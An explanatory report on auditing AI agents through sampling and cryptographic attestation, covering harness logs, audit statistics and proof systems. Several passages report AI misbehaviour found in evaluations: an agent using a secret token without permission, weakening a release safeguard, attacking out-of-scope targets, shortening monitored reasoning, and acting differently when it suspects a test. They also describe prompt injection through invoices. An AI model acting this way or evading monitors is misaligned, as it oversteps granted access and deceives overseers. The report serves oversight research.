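# Cryptographic Attestation and Sampling Audits of AI Agent Behaviour

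## What would it take to know what an agent did when nobody was watching?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Many agents now work with little supervision. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes agents that run real transactions across company boundaries, mostly without a person watching continuously. The organisation behind such an agent may later have to show a regulator, an auditor or a customer what it did. This is difficult for unobserved conduct, meaning the actions that no person or independent system examined when they happened.

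Two kinds of evidence are on offer. In a sampling audit, people examine a selected part of the actions in order to draw a conclusion about all of them. Cryptographic attestation is an umbrella term for mathematical proofs of computation, signed statements from a processor about the code loaded on it, and signed logs. (Accountants use "attestation" for something else, an independent practitioner's examination of a claim.)

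### The agent, the harness and the record

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers and calls the tools. The harness repeats these steps until the task is finished, without a person guiding each one. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines which tools the model may call, how the system recovers from failures and when the run stops.

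Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice. The harness sends the model the text of the invoice and a list of tools with the arguments each one needs. The model returns a tool call, which is a short structured text giving the tool "pay", the payee Keller Ltd, and the amount 4,200 euros. The harness parses the call, sends an instruction to the bank, and places the bank's reply in the next prompt. The model only writes the tool call and other software acts on it, so a fault in that software can make the payment differ from what the model wrote.

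The harness, the software that runs the agent, usually also writes the record of the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging every step among the harness's ordinary functions, along with dispatching tool calls. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the running software. The other three kept an append-only log, but the running software wrote that too. These findings call for a little caution because a language model read the source code and gave the verdicts. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed, but the study's human check did not cover this property.

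### A broker with 100,000 payments

Suppose a broker's agent makes 100,000 payments a month. The broker requires every payment to have a grant, a recorded permission that names the payee and the amount and that a person approved beforehand. A payment breaks this rule if it has no grant, if its payee or amount differs from the grant, or if the grant was approved after the money had left.

The pattern comes from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), which uses the constructed case of a firm that claims "a person approves every external email". In that case, one grant may list several documents for one recipient. The broker needs a similar allowance because approving payments individually, at one minute each, would take about 1,670 hours a month, the work of roughly ten full-time employees. A grant may therefore cover a batch of payments, as long as it names the payee and amount of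 each one.

Three records are relevant to the rule, and each has a different writer. The harness writes the agent's log, an authorisation server run by a separate team writes the list of permissions it grants, and the bank writes the list of payments it executed. The authorisation server and the bank are second writers, meaning parties that keep their own records of the same activity and that neither the agent nor its operating team controls. When a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window, only the harness records it, and Zhao counts the click as an interface event under somebody's account, not as a grant.

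### Five things one may want to know

The question "what did the agent do?" contains at least five others, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the rest open.

One question is which model computed the answers. The broker may have tested and paid for a large model while its supplier quietly served a cheaper one. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how cryptography and AI can serve each other, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note that it is not uncommon for organisations to be suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run. A model is identified mainly by its weights, the numbers produced by training. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same weights can behave differently because each has its own context.

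Much of that context, including the harness, the standing instructions in the model's prompt and the list of permitted tools, concerns the separate question of which software ran. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four identities: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. An attacker who alters the instructions can change the agent's conduct without touching the model. Otsuka and colleagues add that a credential for the running process shows that a trusted process is communicating, but does not guarantee what it will do next.

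*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a record that mentions an action and one from which an auditor can reconstruct it. The paper's example is a log showing that an agent called a database, but containing neither the query nor the data returned. For the broker, the equivalent would be 100,000 lines reading "payment made" with no payees, which would be nearly useless despite their complete coverage.

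An auditor needs a rule as well as a record to judge whether the actions complied. Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes when an auditor applies a machine-checkable rule to a record: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record cannot decide the matter. They prove that the outcome is always undecidable when the rule requires a field that no relevant entry in the record contains. If the broker's systems never store the time of approval, nobody can establish from them that even one of the 100,000 approvals came beforehand, and logging more of the other fields will not help. For this reason, Zhao would have an operator specify the rule, the period, the necessary records and who writes them before anyone checks a claim. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but does not specify which records settle which claim.

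The last question is what the agent and the person who gave approval intended. Allen and colleagues describe automated decisions as a chain in which a human intention becomes a program, and the program turns an input into an output. In their example, the intention is that a car should stop at stop signs. Cryptographic methods can show that the output came from running the program on the input. They don't show whether the program captures the intention, since a program can run exactly as written and still miss half the stop signs.

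The gap is wider with agents because text in their input can redirect them. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an invoice line requesting a further payment to another account. Otsuka and colleagues argue that protected hardware would run the hijacked agent faithfully, and that a proof of its authorisation would be valid, since neither mechanism evaluates why the agent acted. They leave open whether cryptography can ever prove intent. It is just as hard to document what a human approver understood. An employee who reads all 400 lines of a batch produces the same grant as one who approves it unread, so Zhao lists the approver's understanding among the things that even complete records cannot establish.

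### Occurrence and completeness

Auditors' long-standing distinction between occurrence and completeness is useful for the questions about actions and rules. ACCA, an accountancy body, explains it using the wording of ISA 315, the international auditing standard on assessing risks of misstatement. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions and events happened and relate to the audited entity. Completeness means that every event that should have been recorded was recorded.

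An auditor tests occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. To test occurrence, she picks an entry in the agent's log and looks for the matching payment at the bank. To test completeness, she picks a payment from the bank's list and looks for the matching entry in the log. Comparing totals is not enough, since an invented entry and an omitted payment can cancel out. She also needs the completeness test however many log entries she checks, because checking the log against the bank's list one entry at a time won't reveal a payment missing from the log.

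Real harnesses do leave events out of their records. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for one call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this reason or one other left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The saved records looked orderly, and they might pass a test of occurrence because every entry could be true. The researchers noticed the gaps only because their test environment kept a separate ledger of the traffic between harness and model. Of the 365 unaltered records they compared with the ledger, only 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

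A second writer also has limits. The bank's list covers only payments through that bank, so if the agent could reach an account elsewhere, a perfect match between log and list would not show that the log is complete.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Cryptographic attestation relies on a few basic tools, all of which concern data and not events.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. NIST, the US standards institute, describes such functions as secure in its hash standard because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two messages that share one. An auditor who keeps the digest of a log of 100,000 payments can therefore check years later whether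 the log has changed, even by a comma.

A digital signature ties a digest to a signer, who holds a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A small example in RSA, one of the older schemes, uses 33 (the modulus) and 3 as the public key and 7 as the private key. To sign a message whose digest is 2, the signer computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29, as the signature. A verifier computes 29³ = 24,389, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 2, which matches the digest. If somebody has since changed the amount in the message, so that its digest is now 5, the two no longer match. With a modulus as small as 33, anyone could work out the private key, so real keys use a modulus of more than 600 digits.

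NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes using signatures to detect unauthorised changes and authenticate the signatory, and adds that the recipient can show a signature to a third party as evidence. In practice, the check ties the message to a key. If the harness holds the signing key for its own log, it can sign false entries that will pass the check.

A commitment fixes data without revealing it. Suppose the broker wants to fix the grant "Keller Ltd, 4,200 euros" today but keep it confidential until an audit. It picks a long random number r, computes the digest of r together with the text, and publishes only that digest. At the audit it reveals r and the text, and the auditor recomputes the digest. The broker cannot substitute another text, because it would have to find a second input with the same digest. The random number prevents guessing. With 500 possible payees and a million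 possible amounts, there are only 500 million candidate texts, and without r a computer could hash them all within minutes and see which one matches. A commitment shows that the text has stayed the same since publication, but not that it is true.

### An estimate or a verified statement

In a sampling audit of the broker, an auditor draws a few hundred of the 100,000 payments at random and compares the payee, amount and time in each bank entry with those in the grant. She can also check beyond the stored fields by asking the supplier whether the invoice was genuine or asking the approver what he thought he was approving. The result is an estimate about the payments as a group, for example that, with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1 in 100 lacked a valid grant. That would still allow for 999 bad payments in the month, and it does not establish that any particular unexamined payment was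 in order. The estimate also covers only the list she drew from. If that list was the agent's log, payments missing from the log could not be selected.

Cryptographic attestation verifies a statement about a specified object, such as a set of model weights, a program or a file. The strongest form is a certificate that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input. Allen and colleagues explain that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an adversary has only a negligible probability of forging one. For the broker, the certificate might show that a checking program, applied to a log and a grant list with given digests, found an earlier matching grant for every one of the 100,000 entries. No person has to look at the payments, and there is no sampling error. But the certificate covers only those two files. If somebody had deleted forty unapproved payments from the log before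 the broker computed its digest, the program would find a matching grant for each of the remaining 99,960 entries, and the proof would still verify. Cryptographic tools can also show that data came from a particular source, for instance that an invoice came from the supplier's server, without showing that the invoice is correct.

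## How much does a sample say about the actions nobody examined?

Before examining any payments, an auditor can calculate how likely a random sample is to contain a violation. The same calculation limits what she can conclude if the sample contains no violations. A sample is likely to catch widespread violations but can easily miss rare ones.

### The chance of hitting a violation

Call the number of actions N, the number of violations among them b, and the size of the sample n. Write C(N, n) for the number of different ways to pick n items out of N. A sample misses every violation only if all its items come from the N − b clean actions, and there are C(N − b, n) such samples. A random draw makes every possible sample equally likely, so the chance of hitting at least one violation is

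1 − C(N − b, n) / C(N, n).

The chance that a random sample includes a bad action is a hypergeometric probability. If two of ten payments are bad and an auditor samples three, there are 120 possible samples. Of these, 56 contain only good payments, so the chance of catching at least one bad payment is 64 in 120, or 53 per cent.

A simpler formula works when the sample is a small part of the whole. Removing one payment then barely changes the share of violations among the rest, so each draw finds a violation with about the same probability, p = b/N. The chance that all n draws find none is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the example with ten payments this gives 49 per cent, slightly below the exact figure. For 60 payments out of 100,000 the two formulas agree almost exactly.

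Suppose that 5 of the broker's 100,000 payments had no valid grant. A random sample of 60 payments would include one of them about 0.3 per cent of the time. An auditor who drew 60 payments every month from an agent with this record would need almost 28 years, on average, to find a violation.

The auditor needs a sample of about 45,000 payments for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the five violations. If she samples n of the N payments, each violation escapes with probability of about 1 − n/N, so all five escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)⁵, which equals 0.05 when n is about 45,000. The simpler formula would give 60,000 because it assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. At ten minutes per payment, checking 45,000 payments would take 7,500 hours. With 100 violations instead of five, she would need about 3,000 payments, or 500 hours.

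### What follows from a clean sample

Suppose the auditor has examined 60 payments and found nothing wrong. The true violation rate could still be above zero, so she calculates the rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the conventional cutoff. Solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 4.87 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, at most about 4.9 per cent of the payments broke the rule, or up to 4,870 of the broker's payments in the month.

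The bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so the auditor needs about 300 clean items to bring it below 1 per cent and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1 per cent.

The total number of payments hardly affects the bound. If the broker made only 1,000 payments a month, 60 clean items would give a bound of 4.7 per cent instead of 4.9. This is convenient when auditing a busy agent, but it can mislead, because the same rate means more violations as the volume grows. With a million payments a month, the bound from 60 clean items allows up to 48,700 bad payments.

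### A reviewer who misses half of what she sees

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor recognises every violation she examines. Suppose she recognises only half of them. This figure is illustrative, although researchers have measured how often readers notice altered records. A violation is now found only if it is in the sample and she recognises it, so n/N in the calculation becomes half of n/N. The bound after 60 clean items doubles to 9.7 per cent. The table gives the sample sizes.

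| Violations among 100,000 payments | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Same, if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 45,100 | 90,100 |
| 100 | 5.8% | 2,950 | 5,900 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 300 | 600 |
| 5,000 | 95% | 60 | 120 |

With only four violations in the month, this reviewer cannot reach a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, because she would overlook all four about 6 per cent of the time even if she examined all 100,000 payments.

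The calculation also assumes that she misses each violation independently of the others, but reviewers tend to have blind spots. If she cannot tell a well-forged invoice from a genuine one, she will pass every such forgery in the sample, however large the sample is.

### How auditors set the size and choose the items

Financial auditors have separated these two sources of error for decades. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US body that oversees audits of listed companies, calls them sampling risk and nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the possibility that the sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the auditor would reach by testing every item in the same way, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to recognise an error in a document, and it remains even when the auditor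 examines every item. (The board has amended the paragraph on nonsampling risk with effect from 15 December 2026.)

Outside the United States, many countries use versions of the international standard ISA 530. The Irish text, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), distinguishes two ways a sample can mislead an auditor. The auditor may wrongly conclude that a control works, which makes an inappropriate opinion more likely, or that it fails, which usually leads to extra work that reveals the mistake.

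Neither standard prescribes a fixed sample size. India's version, *SA 530*, requires a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level. To choose a sample size, the auditor first sets a tolerable rate of deviation, the highest rate of departures from the rule that she could accept. The PCAOB suggests 5 per cent or less where she intends to rely heavily on the control, and 10 per cent or more where she relies on it less or has other evidence.

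The figure of 60 items comes from the PCAOB's example. With a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and no deviations among 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. By the formula, a population with exactly 5 per cent deviations would produce a clean sample of 60 only 4.6 per cent of the time. If she finds two or more deviations, the PCAOB says, she may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high. In a population with 5 per cent deviations, 42 per cent of samples would contain two or fewer, so finding two gives her little reason to think the true rate is below 5 per cent.

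It would be a mistake to apply the 60-item sample size to AI agents without considering the reasoning behind it. A financial auditor can accept a 5 per cent failure rate in an approval step because she also runs other tests, and because a missing approval often does no harm. The PCAOB notes that a payment without evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised. But a single failure by an agent that can empty an account or delete a database could do serious harm. For the broker, a tolerable rate of 5 per cent would mean accepting up to 5,000 payments a month that break the rule.

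The auditor also has to decide which items to examine. *ISA (NZ) 530*, issued by New Zealand's XRB, defines statistical sampling as random selection and the use of probability theory to evaluate the result. The PCAOB also allows nonstatistical sampling, in which the auditor relies on judgement, but expects the sample to be at least as large as an efficient statistical one. The bounds calculated above do not apply without random selection.

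Auditors who select payments at random can still examine some kinds more heavily than others. The PCAOB tells them to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, such as the very large ones. They can then stratify the rest, dividing them into groups with similar characteristics and sampling each group separately. Suppose 2,000 of the broker's payments went to payees it had never paid before, and all five violations are among them. A sample of sixty payments from this group would have a 14 per cent chance of including a violation, compared with 0.3 per cent for sixty drawn from all the payments. A 95 per cent chance would require about 900 payments instead of 45,000.

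The improvement depends on guessing correctly where the violations are. If the agent had been overpaying long-standing suppliers, an auditor who looked only at new payees would find nothing. She should therefore also draw some payments at random from the other 98,000.

Software can help to pick out risky items. LASER, a method OpenAI's researchers describe on the company's *Alignment Research Blog*, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. Such a selection may turn up many violations, but the auditor cannot estimate the overall rate from it unless she knows how likely each item was to be chosen. If she examined one in ten payments to new payees and one in a thousand of the others, each violation she found among the new payees represents about ten violations, and each one among the others represents about a thousand.

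When a sample contains errors, the auditor projects them onto the whole. In the PCAOB's example, a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 contains $3,000 in overstatements, so the auditor projects $60,000 for all 1,000. US Medicare auditors reclaim overpayments from health care providers on the same principle. An auditor who cannot find the documents for a selected item should ordinarily count it as a deviation. If an agent's logs are sparse, the missing records therefore count against its operator.

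She must also ask what caused each deviation. The PCAOB treats an irregularity as more serious than an error because it may affect other parts of the audit. With an agent, the cause also helps her estimate how many similar cases to expect. A bank outage that garbled one payment may never recur, but a hidden instruction on an invoice template could have redirected every payment to that supplier.

### Judging what an action meant

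A program can check all 100,000 payments against the grant list in seconds, so having people sample them only for that purpose would be wasteful. People are more useful for checks whose rules nobody has managed to write down.

Suppose the broker's agent also recommends investments, and a program checks that each fund's risk class does not exceed the one in the client's file. A client writes that she will need most of her money next spring to buy a flat, and the agent recommends a fund that locks it up for five years. The recommendation passes the check, but anyone who reads the conversation can see that it is unsuitable. The broker could then add a rule about lock-up periods, but would still need somebody to notice the next case that no rule covers.

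OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an example from software work in which a user asked the model to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took the service's secret access token from its settings and used it to read Slack messages as if it were the service. The token was valid, so a credential check would have passed, but nobody had given the agent permission to use it. OpenAI grades such conduct by asking whether a reasonable user would probably not have expected it and would strongly object. That judgement depends on meaning and would be hard to turn into a formal test.

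OpenAI applied this standard to 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra redid the last step of each task with simulated tools, and an automated monitor graded the result. A model can take over some of the reviewer's judgement and examine everything, which removes sampling error but not errors of judgement. In a separate test of whether agents ask for confirmation, OpenAI's staff found that the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operation had needed confirmation.

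People can check the monitor by reading a random sample of the tasks it did not flag, but the sample would have to be very large. If they read 300 of these tasks and found nothing serious, up to 1 per cent of all the unflagged tasks could still contain serious misconduct. That would be about 540 tasks, compared with only 34 that the monitor flagged at the higher severity levels.

The PCAOB says that sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence. For the broker, those would include an approver's reading of a batch.

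### Incomplete lists and predictable draws

All of these calculations assume that the auditor draws from a complete list, so the broker's auditor should sample from the bank's list and not the agent's log. The PCAOB's standard for company accounts has similar advice, which is to look for unrecorded purchases by starting from later cash payments, and for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents. There may be no such outside list for an agent that sends messages or edits files. In that case, taking a larger sample from the agent's log doesn't let the auditor say any more about actions missing from it.

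The list also has to cover the whole period. If the broker switched to a new model on the 20th, a sample from the first two weeks gives no evidence about the agent that made the later payments. The PCAOB recommends a selection method that can select items from the entire period under audit.

A predictable sample is just as damaging. The PCAOB accepts systematic selection, such as every hundredth item, if the starting point is random. If the auditor always takes payments 100, 200, 300 and so on, anyone who knows this can hide violations among the other 99,000. Fixed thresholds are similarly easy to exploit. If she examines every payment above 50,000 euros, a dishonest operator can split a payment of 60,000 into two of 30,000.

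The operator should also finalize the records, for example by publishing a digest of them, before the auditor draws her random numbers. Otherwise, it could learn which 60 payments she will examine and alter only those files. Schemes that sample committed computations follow the same order.

### Rare but severe actions

Serious misconduct by agents can be rare enough that an ordinary sample misses it. Of Astra's 54,218 simulated Codex tasks, 34 (0.063 per cent) were flagged for conduct a reasonable user would strongly object to. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags on the same tasks. A random sample of 60 tasks would have had less than a 4 per cent chance of including any of Astra's 34, and a 95 per cent chance would have required a sample of about 4,600. The flagged cases included changing a safeguard on software releases and giving a recurring agent more permissions than its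 job needed, so a single one could do lasting damage.

An alternative is to stage the dangerous situation and observe the agent there. The UK AI Security Institute did this with Astra, using simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to the OpenAI card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An auditor sampling ordinary work might wait years for such a case. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* similarly reserves conventional tests for rare dangers and uses replayed real traffic to estimate how often misconduct occurs.

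During staged testing, Astra's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world.

### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it in twelve models by giving them 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asking up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation looked like an evaluation. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three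 commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

These scores measure what models can do when asked. The study did not examine whether models raise the question unprompted or act on the answer. Its real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Other measurements are based on what models write in their reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehaviour it had observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from showing almost no such awareness to nearly matching their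 US counterparts within a few months.

A model may also recognise a test without writing so, which is why Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company judged awareness of a test to have shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, which readers would need to correct the test results.

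Some experiments measure how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a few days and used a single environment built to tempt the model, and peralice calls it very tentative. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misconduct increased modestly, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

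In the largest comparison of agents' behaviour in tests and in real use, all six models did worse in a safety test than in similar real situations (Hsu and Arnesen, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether agents respect warnings. When the model guessed this correctly, it succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, it succeeded in 22.8 per cent, presumably because it took the genuine warnings for an attack.

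Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. They caution that the match between test and real cases is approximate and that six models are a small sample. Even so, an auditor cannot correct a good test result by lowering it a standard amount, because she does not know whether the result is too high or too low.

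### Why finished actions are safer to sample

A secret sample of finished actions avoids most of this problem, because the auditor chooses what to examine after the agent has acted. Nothing in the invoice or the tools distinguishes a payment she will examine from one she will not. The agent may still sometimes suspect a test. Infobae reports that models voiced this suspicion 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the time in the real-use cases that Hsu and Arnesen studied, compared with 57.0 to 83.7 per cent in the test. But a false suspicion during real work is equally likely for examined and unexamined payments, so it does not bias the estimate.

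Replaying past tasks resembles real use closely but not perfectly. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, while guessing at random would give 50 per cent. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal the simulation, and newer models are better at noticing them.

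Real use also brings out behaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI reports that, during limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods did unwanted things that the existing tests had not captured. Staff noticed because they were monitoring it, and they paused access while they wrote new tests.

The protection depends on the agent not knowing which actions people will look at. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues in which ten mostly older or smaller models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. When told that somebody might monitor their answers, the models followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model. If the broker's instructions mention that people review all payments above 50,000 euros,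 the agent can infer that smaller ones get less attention. It would be safer to make every payment eligible for review and to tell the agent so.

Keeping the draw secret also does not protect records that the agent writes itself. OpenAI found that merely telling Astra its written reasoning was monitored could lead it to shorten that reasoning disproportionately, and the monitor then sometimes missed what it was meant to detect. An auditor who judges a payment by the agent's own explanation faces the same problem, even if she chose the payment at random a month later. The bank's entry and a telephone call to the supplier give her more reliable evidence.

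## What does a proof of computation certify?

A computation proof is a short piece of data showing that a stated relation holds between given inputs and outputs, for example that every payment in the broker's log has a matching grant. When the auditor sampled by hand, she needed to check about 45,000 of the 100,000 payments for a good chance of finding at least one of the five violations. A proof system needs only about a hundred random checks, because it first rewrites the data so that a single error affects most of it.

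### Turning a rule into equations

The party that makes the proof, the prover, needs the rule in the form of equations, or constraints. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates logic into arithmetic by letting zero stand for true and any positive number for false. The statement a = b becomes (a − b)², which is zero only if the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, since a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are, and "or" becomes multiplication. The broker's requirement that a payment match its grant in payee and amount then reads

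(account paid − account granted)² + (amount paid − amount granted)² = 0.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that proves a client's order is within a $10 million cap without revealing the amount. The agent shows that both the amount and the cap minus the amount, in cents, lie between 0 and 2³². It does this by expressing each number in 32 binary digits, with the constraint b(b − 1) = 0 forcing each digit b to be 0 or 1. An order of $7.35 million leaves 265,000,000 cents below the cap, which is within the range. An order of $12.5 million would leave −250,000,000 cents. Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so this negative number becomes a very large positive one that 32 binary digits cannot express.

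The witness is the set of values that satisfy the constraints, including private inputs and intermediate results as well as the answer. In one of Gabbay's examples, a table has a column for each of the facts 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, and each later column points to the one it builds on. A table containing only 2² = 4 fails the constraints, although the entry is correct, because the column it points to is missing. Each payment in the broker's table would point to its grant in the same way. For a language model, the witness is a trace of the numbers computed from prompt to answer, and it can contain hundreds of billions of them.

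### Why a few random checks catch one error

The prover commits to the witness before it learns which parts the verifier will test. It often does this with a Merkle tree, hashing each entry of the witness and then hashing the digests together in pairs until only one is left. That final digest commits the prover to every entry. The prover can later reveal a single entry and prove it was in the witness by supplying the few other digests needed to recompute the final one.

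A verifier who opened random entries of the original list would, like an auditor taking a sample, probably miss rare bad entries. If one payment in 100,000 is bad, 80 random openings will include no bad payment 99.92 per cent of the time.

An error-correcting code solves this. Suppose the broker made three payments of 4, 7 and 5 thousand euros, with grants for 4, 6 and 5 thousand. Exactly one curve of the form a + bx + cx² has heights 4, 7 and 5 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The prover calculates the height of that curve at x = 4, 5 and 6, and does the same for the grants.

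| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 4 | 7 | 5 | −2 | −14 | −31 |
| Granted | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −6 | −16 |

The original lists differ in one of three positions, but the extended lists differ in four of six. A single wrong amount always has this effect, because two different curves of this form can meet at most twice. For 100,000 payments, the prover uses a polynomial with powers up to x⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ and extends each list to 200,000 positions. Two different such polynomials agree in at most 99,999 positions, so one wrong amount makes the extended lists differ in more than half of them.

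If the lists differ in a fraction d of their positions, k random checks all miss the error with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. The same formula applies to a small audit sample. With d = 1/2 and k = 80, the probability is 2⁻⁸⁰, or less than one in a trillion trillion. For the auditor's five violations among 100,000 payments, d was only 0.00005.

This method of extending a list is a Reed–Solomon code. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving the runs of language models, uses one that doubles the length of the data. A prover may commit to a list that is not a proper extension of anything, so the verifier tests whether the list is close to a proper one. The prover repeatedly folds the list in half using random numbers, and the verifier checks the folds at random positions. A dishonest list can lie partway between two proper ones, which weakens the guarantee from each check. *Sable* makes 153 such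 checks, and by Solberg's error budget each reduces the bound on the chance of successful cheating by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2.

The protection comes from encoding the whole run, not from cryptography in general. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) prove randomly chosen parts of a model's run without this encoding. They point out that a single invalid part goes undetected whenever the sample misses it, however strong the proofs of the other parts are.

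### Testing many equations at once

Comparing two lists is an easy case. When the rules also multiply values, the verifier must check that 100,000 expressions are all zero. Adding them up is not enough, because nonzero values can cancel. Gabbay's sums of squares avoid this with ordinary numbers, but in arithmetic modulo 5 the squares of 1 and 2 add up to 0. The verifier therefore gives each expression a random weight and asks the prover to show that the weighted sum is zero. If any expression is nonzero, the weighted sum is almost certainly nonzero too.

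The sumcheck protocol, from 1992, lets a prover demonstrate the sum of a list of numbers without the verifier adding them up. Suppose the prover claims that 1, 2, 3 and 4 total 10. These numbers are the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up g over the two values of y and sends the result, 3 + 4x.
2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they total 10. It then picks a random x, say 5, which gives 23.
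3. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) total 23. It sends g(5, y) = 11 + y.
4. The verifier confirms that 11 + 12 = 23 and picks a random y, say 3, which gives 14. It then checks a single value, g(5, 3) = 14, against the committed data.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different line in step 1, such as 3 + 5x. Two different lines meet at most once, so their values almost always differ at a random x. At x = 5 the false line gives 28 instead of the true 23, and the prover then has to justify 28 in the next round.

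Each round halves the number of terms, so 17 rounds are enough for 100,000 expressions. The chance of accepting a false claim is at most the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomials, divided by the number of possible challenges. Sable draws these challenges from about 2¹²⁴ values. For 17 rounds and polynomials of degree 3, the chance is at most 51 in 2¹²⁴, or less than 2⁻¹¹⁸.

### Replacing the live verifier by a hash

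Up to this point, a live verifier has chosen the random numbers after each of the prover's messages. An auditor who receives the proof a year later cannot take part in that exchange. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random numbers with ones derived from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The prover cannot predict the hash before fixing its commitments, and any change to them produces new random numbers. The auditor recomputes the hashes and repeats the verifier's checks.

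The hash has to cover the statement as well as the commitments. Gopalakrishna's system includes in the hash the order's reference, the two agents, the version of the rule and a fresh number for each request. A valid proof for one order therefore fails if somebody attaches it to another order.

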